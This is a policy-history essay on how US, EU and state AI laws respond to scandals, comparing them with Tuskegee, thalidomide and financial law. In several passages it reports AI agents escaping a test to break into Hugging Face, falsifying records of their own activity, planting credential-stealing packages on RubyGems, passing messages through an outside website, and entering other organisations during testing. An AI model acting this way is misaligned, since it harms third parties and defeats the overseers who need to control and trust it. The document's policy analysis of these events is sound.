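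The break-in at Hugging Face probably did not prompt the one provision that seems to respond to it. The July version of the bill, by then called the FRONTIER Act, counted it as a "critical safety incident" if a model deceived its developer to get round controls and this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The June draft had omitted deception, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* pointed out, but state laws already covered it, so the sponsors could have drawn on those. The file name of Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), which includes the new wording, dates the summary to 21 July, the day of OpenAI's disclosure. Unless someone had told the sponsors about the break-in in advance, they wrote the clause without knowing about it.

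The same goes for the other changes between June and July. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the deadline for reporting an incident fell from 15 days to 72 hours, and the section on whistleblowers was removed. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bill on 23 July with four cosponsors, two from each party, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that it went to committee the same day. This was two days after the disclosure, and a reader who knew only that would probably have assumed that the disclosure led to the bill.

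The Anthropic episode is a more likely influence. The July bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model only after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", and no other federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days. The company could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, whereas Anthropic had been given 90 minutes and no hearing. Trahan's summary does not mention the episode, but the sponsors had six weeks to consider it, and the clause would have prevented a repeat.

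### The three proposals of December 2026

There were three leading proposals by early December. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act in the Senate on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer had published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and later a discussion draft. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the three in the newsletter Transformer. All of them would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models.

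| | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican sponsor | None on the revised bill | None | One |
| What triggers federal action | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk (July text) | A planned release | Planned release or use inside the company |
| Who examines models | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators working inside companies |
| Power to block | Temporary suspension orders (July text) | No release without approval | Commerce Secretary can refuse release |

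The July text of FRONTIER defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Every company that has trained one, or has started to, must report critical safety incidents and publish a report on each new model. Companies with over $50 million in revenue that have spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years must also publish a safety plan, follow it, and pay for an annual audit. The largest, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion, must retain a licensed private verifier with permanent access to their records. Fines run up to $1 million a day for each violation, and $10 million for defying an emergency order.

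The verifier must judge whether a company has reduced catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. ARI objected that a company with a strong incentive to release a dangerous model would still make the first decision to release it. Katz and colleagues complained in 1973 that research review committees got no guidance on how to make this kind of trade-off. *The FRONTIER Act* and its official summary do define catastrophic risk numerically, as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Supporters prefer verifiers to fixed standards because the technology changes so fast. Andrew Freedman of the organisation Fathom, in a statement carried by Capitol Releases, argued that writing perfect rules and freezing them would not work.

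MONITOR goes further by requiring approval before any advanced model comes out. Hashim and colleagues describe this as putting the Trump administration's existing practice into law, which fairly describes what officials had been doing since June.

SAFE AI, the strongest of the three, would require models to meet safety standards set by the government. It would also let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation require companies to stay within limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and to maintain meaningful human oversight. In effect, the centre could ban fully automated AI research. This power addresses the warnings, since no known incident involved AI research that had run out of control. The bill's liability rule fits the summer's events more closely, because it would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that affect third parties, as happened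 to Hugging Face. The sponsors pointed to both the incidents and the warnings. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' office, Jacobs complained of models that "break out of test environments", while Beyer cited recent incidents and "the growing chorus of warnings from experts".

None of the bills would clearly have stopped the break-in. MONITOR's licence applies to release, and one of the two models was a prototype that OpenAI had not released. SAFE AI would have evaluators test models before companies use them internally, but the models broke out during a test, so more testing would help only if the tests were also secure. Under FRONTIER's July text, OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in as a loss of control. An emergency order would have been much harder to justify. The damage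 apparently fell far short of the bill's definition of catastrophe, so the Secretary would have had to find that something far worse was close.

A reporting duty might have made more difference to Australia. Under the July text, reports go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce and to state attorneys general who ask for them. American officials might then have learned of the Medicare breach in June, if it counted as a loss of control. But the Australian government would still have depended on those officials, or on OpenAI, to tell it.

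The clearest change after the summer concerned pre-emption, the overriding of state laws by federal law. The June draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill, aimed at laws such as those of California, New York and Illinois, barred states from imposing new duties on developers over catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports, with no end date. Bullock had called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its pre-emption made it worse than nothing. By December none of the three proposals overrode stronger state laws.

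The Democrats had also won the midterm elections in the meantime, and many of them had opposed pre-emption from the start, so the incidents may not explain the bill's concession to the states. Obernolte, who had led the July bill, had not put his name to the revised one, though Trahan said they were still talking. The concession may therefore have lost the bill its most important Republican. Luca and colleagues' work on gun laws suggests that the party in power largely decides how a legislature responds to a shock, and the revised bill looks like another example.

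Both bills would take time to put their main protections in place. SAFE AI would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost at once, but most of its provisions would take effect 18 months after enactment. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in July 2028, two years after the break-in at Hugging Face. FRONTIER's July text gave the new Under Secretary 180 days to write the main rules, including the minimum requirements for safety plans and a licensing system for verifiers.

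### The White House's deadline for auditors

The White House moved sooner, unveiling a Super Intelligence Force (SI Force) in early October, led by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton (Hashim and Irwin, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, 2026). The same week Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue". By 4 December the SI Force had told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month.

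This differed sharply from the executive order of June, which had promised not to require anyone's permission, and from Trump's posts in September. The administration may have come to take the incidents more seriously than its public language suggested, or it may have wanted to show that no new law was needed. Either way, the remedy of outside audits was already in the June draft, before the public had heard about rogue agents.

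The deadline does not depend on any of the three bills, so companies face it whether or not Congress acts, but a later administration could also abandon it without asking Congress. The White House gave responsibility for AI safety to the head of the intelligence agencies three weeks after Trahan told an audience in September that her bill would put it in the Commerce Department, where the public could see it, "rather than buried inside the national security apparatus".

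## AI laws written before a disaster in Europe and California

Before any frontier model had caused a public disaster, the European Union (EU) and California passed laws that require AI companies to report some incidents. These laws are the strongest evidence against the view that governments oversee AI only in response to scandals. Both were in place when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but they were not fully ready for the break-in because they mostly require a report only after someone or something has been harmed.

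### The proposal of 2021 and the Dutch benefits affair

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Act regulates AI systems mainly by their use. It bans a few uses, such as some kinds of social scoring. It classes others as high-risk, including systems that screen job applicants, grade students or help decide who gets public benefits, and systems that keep products such as medical devices safe. Developers of high-risk systems must manage the risks, use suitable data, keep records and make sure that people can oversee the system. Developers must also monitor the system after release and report serious incidents (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026, *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*). The rules for chatbots and image generators are lighter and mainly require that people be told they are dealing with AI. The Act adds no new rules for most other software, such as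 spam filters.

Part of the EU's AI Act was a response to a scandal. For years the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud and made many repay everything they had received. It chose whom to investigate partly with an algorithm that treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Three months later, the European Commission's proposal for the Act listed systems that decide on public benefits as high-risk. The European Parliament later added a requirement that public bodies assess how a high-risk system would affect people's rights before using it. Campaigners such as Amnesty International used the Dutch case to argue for such assessments.

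The affair can't have prompted the proposal itself, because the Commission had already set out its plan for high-risk AI in a white paper in February 2020. The Act's ban on collecting faces from the internet to build recognition databases is a clearer response to a scandal. In January 2020, newspapers exposed the American company Clearview AI for doing this, and the Parliament later added the ban to the Commission's text. Much of the rest came from ordinary European product law, which requires manufacturers of lifts and toys to show that their products are safe before selling them. The Commission expected AI to bring new dangers and extended the same approach to software.

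### Rules for models after ChatGPT

A general-purpose model has no single use, so it didn't fit a law that sorted AI by use. National governments, acting through the Council, started drafting provisions on general-purpose systems in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. But legislators added the separate section on general-purpose models in the wake of that release, according to Herbosch (2026) in the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*.

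Members of the Parliament debated whether to treat every general-purpose system as high-risk. Weatherbed reported in *The Verge* in June 2023 that OpenAI had asked for several amendments to the draft, and that some of its suggestions ended up in the legislation. That November, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on models. Negotiators agreed on binding rules in December, and the Act came into force on 1 August 2024.

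Under the final text, developers of general-purpose models must document how the model works, publish a summary of its training data and have a copyright policy. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer of such a model must also test it, including by deliberately trying to provoke unwanted behavior, and must assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

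ChatGPT's release was a focusing event but hardly a scandal, since it fascinated people far more than it outraged them. The duties for the largest models rest mostly on forecasts of harm. Developers can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice, which lists four systemic risks: loss of control, harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. When the negotiators reached their deal, no model was publicly known to have caused a disaster of any of these kinds. ChatGPT's release therefore explains the timing of legislators' turn to models much better than it explains the duties they chose.

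### California's two attempts

California's first bill on frontier models, SB 1047, was stricter than anything the state has passed since. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) lists among the bill's provisions a ban on releasing certain dangerous models, compulsory audits and a dedicated regulatory board. Developers would also have had to keep the ability to shut a model down. The legislature passed the bill in 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. In his veto message, Newsom agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected that the bill singled out models for their size and cost and ignored how people would use them. Several large AI companies had lobbied against the bill, so his stated reasons may not be the only ones.

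The same month, Newsom asked three experts, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, for a report on how California should regulate generative AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) came out in June 2025 and took no position on any bill. It is close to an official argument for overseeing AI before it causes harm. Bommasani and colleagues argued that the evidence for a rule should include more than observed harms, and could come from simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other technologies. They also argued that early choices about a technology and its rules should be made deliberately because they tend to persist, as they did with the internet.

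Their recommendations were fairly mild. They wanted companies to publish more about their models, and favoured legal protection for whistleblowers, outside testing and a system for reporting harm after a model's release. They accepted thresholds based on computing power as imperfect but necessary, provided officials could change them.

The report also describes a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians, in which 48% were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38% were optimistic or excited. The survey showed no sign of the anger that Culpepper and colleagues found in people who had just read about a corporate scandal.

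Newsom signed the second bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto. It covers developers of frontier models, defined as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. An earlier version analysed by the California State Assembly set the revenue threshold at $100 million.

The California Legislature's *SB 53* requires large AI developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to follow it. The law defines a catastrophe as 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model and send the state's Office of Emergency Services a quarterly summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models. The law protects employees who report dangers.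 The state attorney general enforces it and can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

SB 53 sets no minimum safety standard. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that a company could comply by announcing that it does "essentially nothing" about the risks the law covers, and could drop an inconvenient promise by publishing a new policy. That is a fair reading of the law, although few large companies would want to publish such a policy. In practice, SB 53 holds companies to what they have already promised, which probably explains why the leading AI companies did not publicly oppose it and some supported it, as the law firm Mintz (2025) noted.

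New York followed much the same path within a single bill. The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of severe harm, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that, unlike SB 53, the RAISE Act exempts universities, covers only models developed or operated at least partly in New York, and requires frontier developers to register with the state. The law also lacks California's protection for whistleblowers.

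*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, finds the same pattern across the country. The strictest bills failed, and the modest ones that resembled what companies already did became law.

### What Europe postponed and what it added

The European duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. On 19 November 2025, before most of those duties had applied, the Commission proposed to amend the Act (Council of the European Union, *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026). The proposal was part of a wider campaign. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council press release on the website of the EU's diplomatic service, counts ten packages of this kind since February 2025, meant to simplify laws in areas from agriculture to defence.

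The European Union's resulting law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the starting date to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's list, such as hiring and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. It also weakened companies' duty to train their staff in AI and left machinery mostly to a separate law.

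According to its preamble, the delay was needed because the technical standards for companies and the national authorities that would check compliance were both late. Nothing in it suggests that high-risk systems had turned out to be safer than legislators thought in 2024. By contrast, when the National Institutes of Health loosened the American guidelines on genetic engineering in 1978, experts had already agreed that the most common experiments were harmless.

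The Parliament approved the package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Pisonero Hernández reports in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* that the Greens and the Left complained that the EU had "yielded to blackmail", while several groups, mostly on the right, thought the package did not go far enough.

The delay also covers the rules on public benefits, despite the Dutch scandal. If the new date holds, these rules will start to apply almost seven years after the Dutch government fell.

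The Omnibus also contains an addition that was clearly a reaction to a scandal. In late December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI added a new image-editing tool to Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. Within days, people were using it to make realistic sexual images of real women and girls. Briefly's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* cites an estimate by the Paris organisation AI Forensics that the tool produced at least 6,700 sexual images on 5 and 6 January.

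The Commission had published its proposal about six weeks before the Grok scandal began. AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) shows that by April the Parliament and the Council each wanted to add a ban to the Act's list of prohibited practices. They agreed on one in May, and Michael McNamara, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, called it "a key part of the Parliament's mandate" in a statement carried by PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. The law does not name Grok. But apps for "undressing" people in photographs had existed for years, and the clause appeared only after the news broke, which is good evidence that the scandal prompted it.

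The ban is broader than the case that prompted it. Companies may not offer an AI system that is meant to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or to make child sexual abuse material. They also may not offer a system that can foreseeably and repeatedly be made to produce such material, unless it has reasonable safeguards. The ban also covers people who use an AI system for these purposes. AlgorithmWatch supported the addition because existing EU rules mainly dealt with how such images spread on platforms, while the new clause applies to the tools that make them.

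According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's summary, *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, the ban took effect on 2 December 2026, eleven months after the scandal and a year before the first postponed duties. Part of that one-year gap is unrelated to the scandal, because a ban on one practice needs no technical standards and hardly any preparation. Still, within a few months the Grok affair changed the contents of a bill meant to lighten the Act.

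### The Hugging Face break-in as a test

The break-in at Hugging Face was the first serious test of the new duties to report incidents.

| | EU AI Act | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations |
| What developers must report | Serious incidents, defined by the harm they cause | Physical or catastrophic harm, and some deception by a model | Same as California |
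| Deadline | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours |

Legislators wrote the European definition of a serious incident before the section on models and never adapted it. An incident counts if it leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Herbosch thinks that only harm to property could plausibly apply to the break-in at Hugging Face, and that "property" seems to mean physical objects. The models damaged none, so on a literal reading OpenAI did not have to report the break-in.

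The Commission had noticed the problem. Under its guidelines and the Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, serious incidents include serious cybersecurity breaches. Neither document binds a court. Herbosch still finds this reading convincing, because the reporting duty is meant to alert regulators to emerging dangers, and an attack on another company by some 700 AI agents is surely such a danger.

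A second difficulty is that the Act covers models on the European market, and the model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI did not plan to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July while the incident was under way, also took part. Herbosch argues that Sol's involvement was enough to bring the whole incident under the Act. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that the incident probably falls outside the reporting duty because the Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market. Herbosch's reading fits the purpose of the law better, but a court might not accept it.

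OpenAI reported the break-in to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on models. But it did not report an incident in May 2026 in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. Independent security researchers revealed the incident in September. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm they had tried to exploit security flaws. The company also did not disclose that its agents had used a German-language website as a message board. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* suggests that OpenAI may interpret the reporting duty rather narrowly.

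The RubyGems case also shows that any duty of this kind has a weakness, because it depends on a company noticing an incident and deciding that it counts. Internal monitoring had detected only 24 of the 480 incidents that Mumtaz and colleagues sampled from a public database. The true share is probably higher, because an incident that a company finds and fixes quietly may never reach such a database.

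California's law covers the break-in less well than Europe's. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the law's four kinds of "critical safety incident" with the European definition. Theft of model weights (the files that make up a trained model) and loss of control of a model count only if they lead to death or injury. The third kind is harm from a catastrophic risk. None of these three fits a break-in that hurt nobody. The fourth is deception by a model to get round its developer's controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This kind comes closest, because some of OpenAI's agents did falsify records of their own activity. But a developer that doubts whether the risk has gone up can conclude that it has nothing to report.

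New York copied California's definition, and its law was not due to take effect until January 2027 anyway.

The Institute for Law & AI, which studies how law should deal with advanced AI, found further faults in SB 53. A report only has to describe the incident briefly, give its date, explain why the law covers it, and state whether the company was using the model internally. The Office of Emergency Services has no specific power to demand an investigation or a follow-up, and it can't pass a report to other developers whose models might fail in the same way. It is also unclear whether OpenAI's internal model was large enough for the law to cover it.

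The institute's main recommendation is to base reporting on events that anyone can recognise rather than on judgments about risk. A company would have to report whenever a model got round its controls or attacked a computer system on its own, even if no one was harmed. The duty would apply to all of a frontier developer's models, including small ones and ones still in training. Officials could add new kinds of incident by regulation, order a company to investigate, and legally compel its staff to answer questions. The institute also wants companies to report near misses, but it would leave much more to the companies' own judgment of what matters.

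Newsom has already asked for some of this in Executive Order N-9-26, which requires state officials to recommend changes to the law, including a definition of critical safety incidents that would cover a loss of control like the one at OpenAI. On 10 August he also announced a programme to defend the state's infrastructure against AI-enabled attacks (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, *Governor Newsom announces new AI cyber defense program*, 2026). So an incident is now leading California to revise a law it wrote before a disaster.

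### Whether early rules last

The record so far is short and mixed. The European duties for the largest models survived the Omnibus, and SB 53 is still in force. But SB 1047 never became law, New York removed the strictest part of RAISE, and Europe delayed its high-risk rules by at least a year. These setbacks could mean that rules not prompted by a scandal have too few defenders.

But rules with a scandal behind them have had similar trouble. California's legislature cut the audits from its companion chatbot bill weeks after the Raine family sued, and Europe postponed the rules written in response to the Dutch affair, among others. The cost to companies seems to explain the pattern better than scandal does. SB 53 mostly requires developers to write down and follow their existing practices, while Europe's high-risk rules would affect thousands of firms that had not prepared for them. The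 Grok scandal may have helped the ban on fake nude images, but few companies wanted to defend the practice anyway.

An early law can also matter most after something has gone wrong. On 2 August 2026, twelve days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on models. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose Claude models had got into three other organisations during testing, had handed over documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the first requests dealt with security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The Commission could make these requests because the law already existed, whereas Congress was still discussing what its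 law should say.

In early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Bloomberg account cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The investigations could open that month or slip to January, and could lead to fines of up to 3% of annual sales. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies to its requests. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but the Act exempts research, and some lawyers doubt that it covers testing at all. If those lawyers are right, Europe's rules for the largest models do not apply during testing, which is when both companies lost control of their models.

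## What scandal-built rules miss and what they lock in

Legislators who write a rule after a scandal tend to fit it so closely to the incident that they leave gaps elsewhere. The drafters of Europe's AI Act, by contrast, had no runaway test to learn from.

The table compares the main cases on the five questions from the start of this history. The last column gives the time from public exposure to the first rule.

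| Case and first rule | Known beforehand | Route to the public | Earlier draft or model | Main omission | Time before a major change | Exposure to rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuskegee: National Research Act, 1974 | Almost everything, within medicine | An insider's documents and a reporter | Committee review since 1966 | Privately funded research | 7 years, then 26 under the Common Rule | Nearly 2 years |
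| Army germ tests: law of 1977 | Everything, within the army | Senate testimony, newspapers, then the army | None known | Consent | 20 years | Under 5 months from the army's full account |
| British ethics committees, 1967 | Some doubtful experiments | No major scandal | American order of 1966 | Legal force | 6 years | Not applicable |
| Genetic engineering: guidelines of 1976 | A possible danger | The scientists' own letter | None | Private companies | 2½ years | No harm; 23 months from the letter |
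| Companion chatbots: California's SB 243, 2025 | Warnings about attachment | A mother's lawsuit | A law on addictive feeds | Gradual dependence | Too early to say | About 1 year |
| Break-ins by AI agents, 2026 | Earlier incidents, within OpenAI | OpenAI's disclosure | Much of the main bills | No federal law yet | Not applicable | No law after 4½ months |
| Duties for frontier models: EU 2024, California 2025 | Forecasts of harm | No scandal | SB 1047, in California | Most incidents that hurt nobody | None so far | Laws came first, by 24 and 10 months |

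Governments look quicker than they were if we count only the first rule after a scandal. The Belmont Report came nearly seven years after the Tuskegee story broke, and the Common Rule came nearly nineteen years after.

In the older cases, most of the delay came before the exposure. The Tuskegee study ran for forty years before a newspaper reported it, and San Francisco residents learned of the 1950 spraying about 26 years later. The AI cases came out much faster. Sewell Setzer's mother sued eight months after his death, and Australians learned of the Medicare breach after about three months. AI harms may be harder to hide, but the table can't include any that are still hidden.

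Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that the AI Incident Database, which held 1,200 incidents by October 2025, has too few minor events and too many famous ones because it draws on media reports. Self-driving cars can be checked against other records, because California requires companies testing them on public roads to report every collision and also records how many miles the cars drive. Most kinds of AI have no such record. Abraham and colleagues advise reading an empty record as "absence of evidence", since it may only mean that nobody was looking for incidents.

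### Thalidomide and the drug law of 1962

One of the best-known American drug laws followed a disaster caused by a drug that the government had refused to approve. Thalidomide was a sedative, popular in West Germany from the late 1950s, that doctors also gave to pregnant women for morning sickness. It caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide. In 1960 an American company applied to sell it in the United States. Under a 1938 law, a company had to show that a new drug was safe, but could start selling it if the FDA did not act within 60 days. Frances Kelsey, the FDA doctor reviewing the application, thought the safety data were inadequate and refused to approve the drug.

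Senator Estes Kefauver, a Tennessee Democrat, had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959. According to FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*, he was interested in high prices and extravagant advertising. Tantibanchachai writes in *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* that Kefauver alerted the press to thalidomide in July 1962 to revive a bill that was losing momentum. Americans then learned that the company had given out more than 2.5 million thalidomide tablets through some 1,200 doctors, in what amounted to an unregulated trial. About 20,000 patients took them, at least 207 of them pregnant, and 17 had babies with deformities. Congress passed the bill unanimously on 2 October, and President Kennedy signed it eight days later.

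Parts of the law did respond to thalidomide. Kefauver added provisions that the FDA had drafted to prevent a similar disaster. Companies had to send the FDA a detailed plan before testing a drug on people, and they could no longer start selling a drug just because officials had missed a deadline.

But the law's most important requirement, that companies prove through controlled studies that a drug works, was already in Kefauver's bill and would not have stopped thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. Kefauver had originally wanted to lower drug prices, but *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases, points out that most of the provisions meant to increase price competition had gone by the time the bill passed. The scandal helped the parts of the bill that senators could present as protecting patients, but did little for the part meant to lower prices.

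### Harms that fall outside the story

The 1962 law also required informed consent from people in drug trials, ten years before the Tuskegee story broke. It did not protect the men in Macon County, because the government's own doctors there were not testing a new drug. Congress had required consent only in the setting where the scandal that prompted the law happened. The Common Rule has a similar gap, because it covers only federally supported research.

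A scandal also needs a victim reporters can name. Of all the San Franciscans who breathed in the army's bacteria, only Edward Nevin's family had a death they could blame on them. The 1977 law dealt with future tests and gave people no way to find out whether earlier ones had made them ill.

Some harms appear only when small effects on many people are added together. If a political campaign used AI to shift each voter's opinion very slightly, it might change an election without noticeably harming any particular person. Research review boards, whose rules grew out of a study that injured identifiable men, weigh the risks to each subject and would not count such a harm.

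Slow harms usually don't produce a single event that makes the news, which helps explain why California's chatbot law covers suicide but not gradual dependence.

Harms that have never happened are the hardest to legislate against. A legislator who wants limits on automated AI research, for example, has to rely on forecasts, which opponents can easily dismiss.

Such gaps have causes other than scandals. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) studied reports on AI that official committees in 18 American states published, mostly from 2023 to 2025. The states had set up these committees to promote growth, improve public services and govern AI responsibly, and few of the committees were responding to a particular scandal. The reports still framed harms "as individual rather than systemic". For example, when committees worried about biased software, they tended to recommend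 a risk assessment of the software without asking whether the bias came from the police work or housing market behind the data.

The researchers also compared the reports with 65 documents from the academic literature on AI risks. Half of the reports mentioned that AI can work worse for some groups of people, compared with 17% of the documents. About one in six reports mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, compared with 57% of the documents. Only one report mentioned the loss of human agency, which a third of the documents discussed. None of the reports mentioned AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, but 48% of the documents did.

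The comparison is somewhat unfair to the committees, because the academic documents were chosen for cataloguing risks and so would mention more of them. But even a passing mention counted, which makes the committees' count of zero harder to excuse. Migineishvili and colleagues connect the narrow framing with an assumption that AI is inevitable and its harms only need managing. They also found that industry was heavily represented. In New Jersey, 19 of the 35 outside participants came from companies and three from civic groups.

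The academic literature also had gaps. None of the state reports mentioned risks from several AI agents acting together, and only 3% of the literature did. In September 2026, ARI and its allies wrote to the Senate about "this summer's wave of multi-agent AI incidents".

### How the rules harden

A law written around one case can stay the same long after people have forgotten the case, partly because the case supplies the law's definitions. Herder (2023), in *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*, warns against building drug regulation around a single case. The FDA's approval of aducanumab, a disputed drug for Alzheimer's disease, had prompted several reforms. Herder looked at other drugs approved through the same fast route, interviewed senior officials, and concluded that the problem was the agency's priorities. Reformers who concentrate on a single drug, even one as harmful as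 thalidomide, can overlook the institution that handled it.

*Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* makes the stronger claim that the drug laws of 1938 and 1962 locked in animal testing. Thalidomide does not cause birth defects in pregnant rats and mice, the most common laboratory animals, so the animal testing that thalidomide made popular might have missed thalidomide itself. The paper is a polemic, and its example is less decisive than it sounds, because rabbits do develop the defects. That supports testing on more species as much as it supports giving up on animal testing.

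Rules also create institutions that have reasons to keep them. The professional staff who run American review boards, for instance, know the rules better than anyone and would have to help rewrite them. Even unselfish staff have a reason to resist change, because an official who relaxes a rule will get the blame if someone is hurt but very little credit for the studies that go faster.

After 1962, the FDA had to choose between the risk of approving unsafe drugs and the risk of delaying drugs that would have saved lives. According to *Orphans in the Market*, it chose to emphasize checking drugs before sale. The parents of a child harmed by a drug know which drug it was, but a patient who dies because a company never developed a treatment usually has no idea that one was possible.

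This makes the costs of such a law hard to see and measure. Tantibanchachai reports that the FDA approved an average of 46.2 new single-drug products a year before the 1962 law and 15.7 in the decade after it, a fall of two-thirds. Critics blamed the law for this fall and for higher prices. Some of the fall must have been intended, because the law was supposed to keep useless drugs off the market. Comparing approvals before and after the law also can't separate its effect from that of other changes in the 1960s, such as chemists running out of easy discoveries. Nobody therefore knows how many useful drugs patients lost, though they probably lost some.

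Patients with rare diseases were one group of losers that did eventually become visible. Trials under the new law were expensive, and companies had little reason to pay for them when only a few thousand people had the disease. People began to call drugs for these diseases "orphans". The patients could tell that they were missing out, and they could organise. Congress passed the Orphan Drug Act in 1983, 21 years after the law that had added to their problem.

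### Romano and Coffee on laws made in a crisis

Scholars of financial law have long argued over whether laws made in response to scandals last too long or fade too soon. The Yale law professor Roberta Romano argues in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* (2014) that they last too long. Congress passes most major financial laws during a crisis, when nobody yet knows what went wrong. Legislators have to do something, so they adopt proposals that advocates had already prepared. These proposals fit the problem badly, but once they become law they are very hard to repeal because both chambers and usually the President have to agree.

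Romano's main example is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed a run of accounting scandals. The act made auditors vouch for each company's internal financial controls. Congress had copied this rule from a 1991 banking law, and according to Romano nobody analysed whether it would suit public companies of every size. The rule was expensive for small companies, and Congress took eight years to exempt the smallest. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which followed the global financial crisis, ran to 848 pages and called for 400 new regulations, but it did not deal with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored mortgage companies that she places at the centre of the crisis.

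Romano would give such laws an expiry date. After five or six years, when people should know more about what caused the crisis and what the law has done, a panel of independent experts would judge the law against criteria written into it and recommend that Congress renew, revise or repeal it. If the responsible committees did nothing, the recommendation would go to a vote anyway. She also wants regulators to have the power to grant exemptions and test different rules on a small scale.

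In the late 1970s, 35 American states passed laws that made government agencies periodically justify their existence. Romano reads the studies of these reviews as favourable on the whole, though she admits the studies are few and mostly qualitative. The states closed some agencies, none of them major, and improved others. Many states later lost interest because the reviews took so much time and money.

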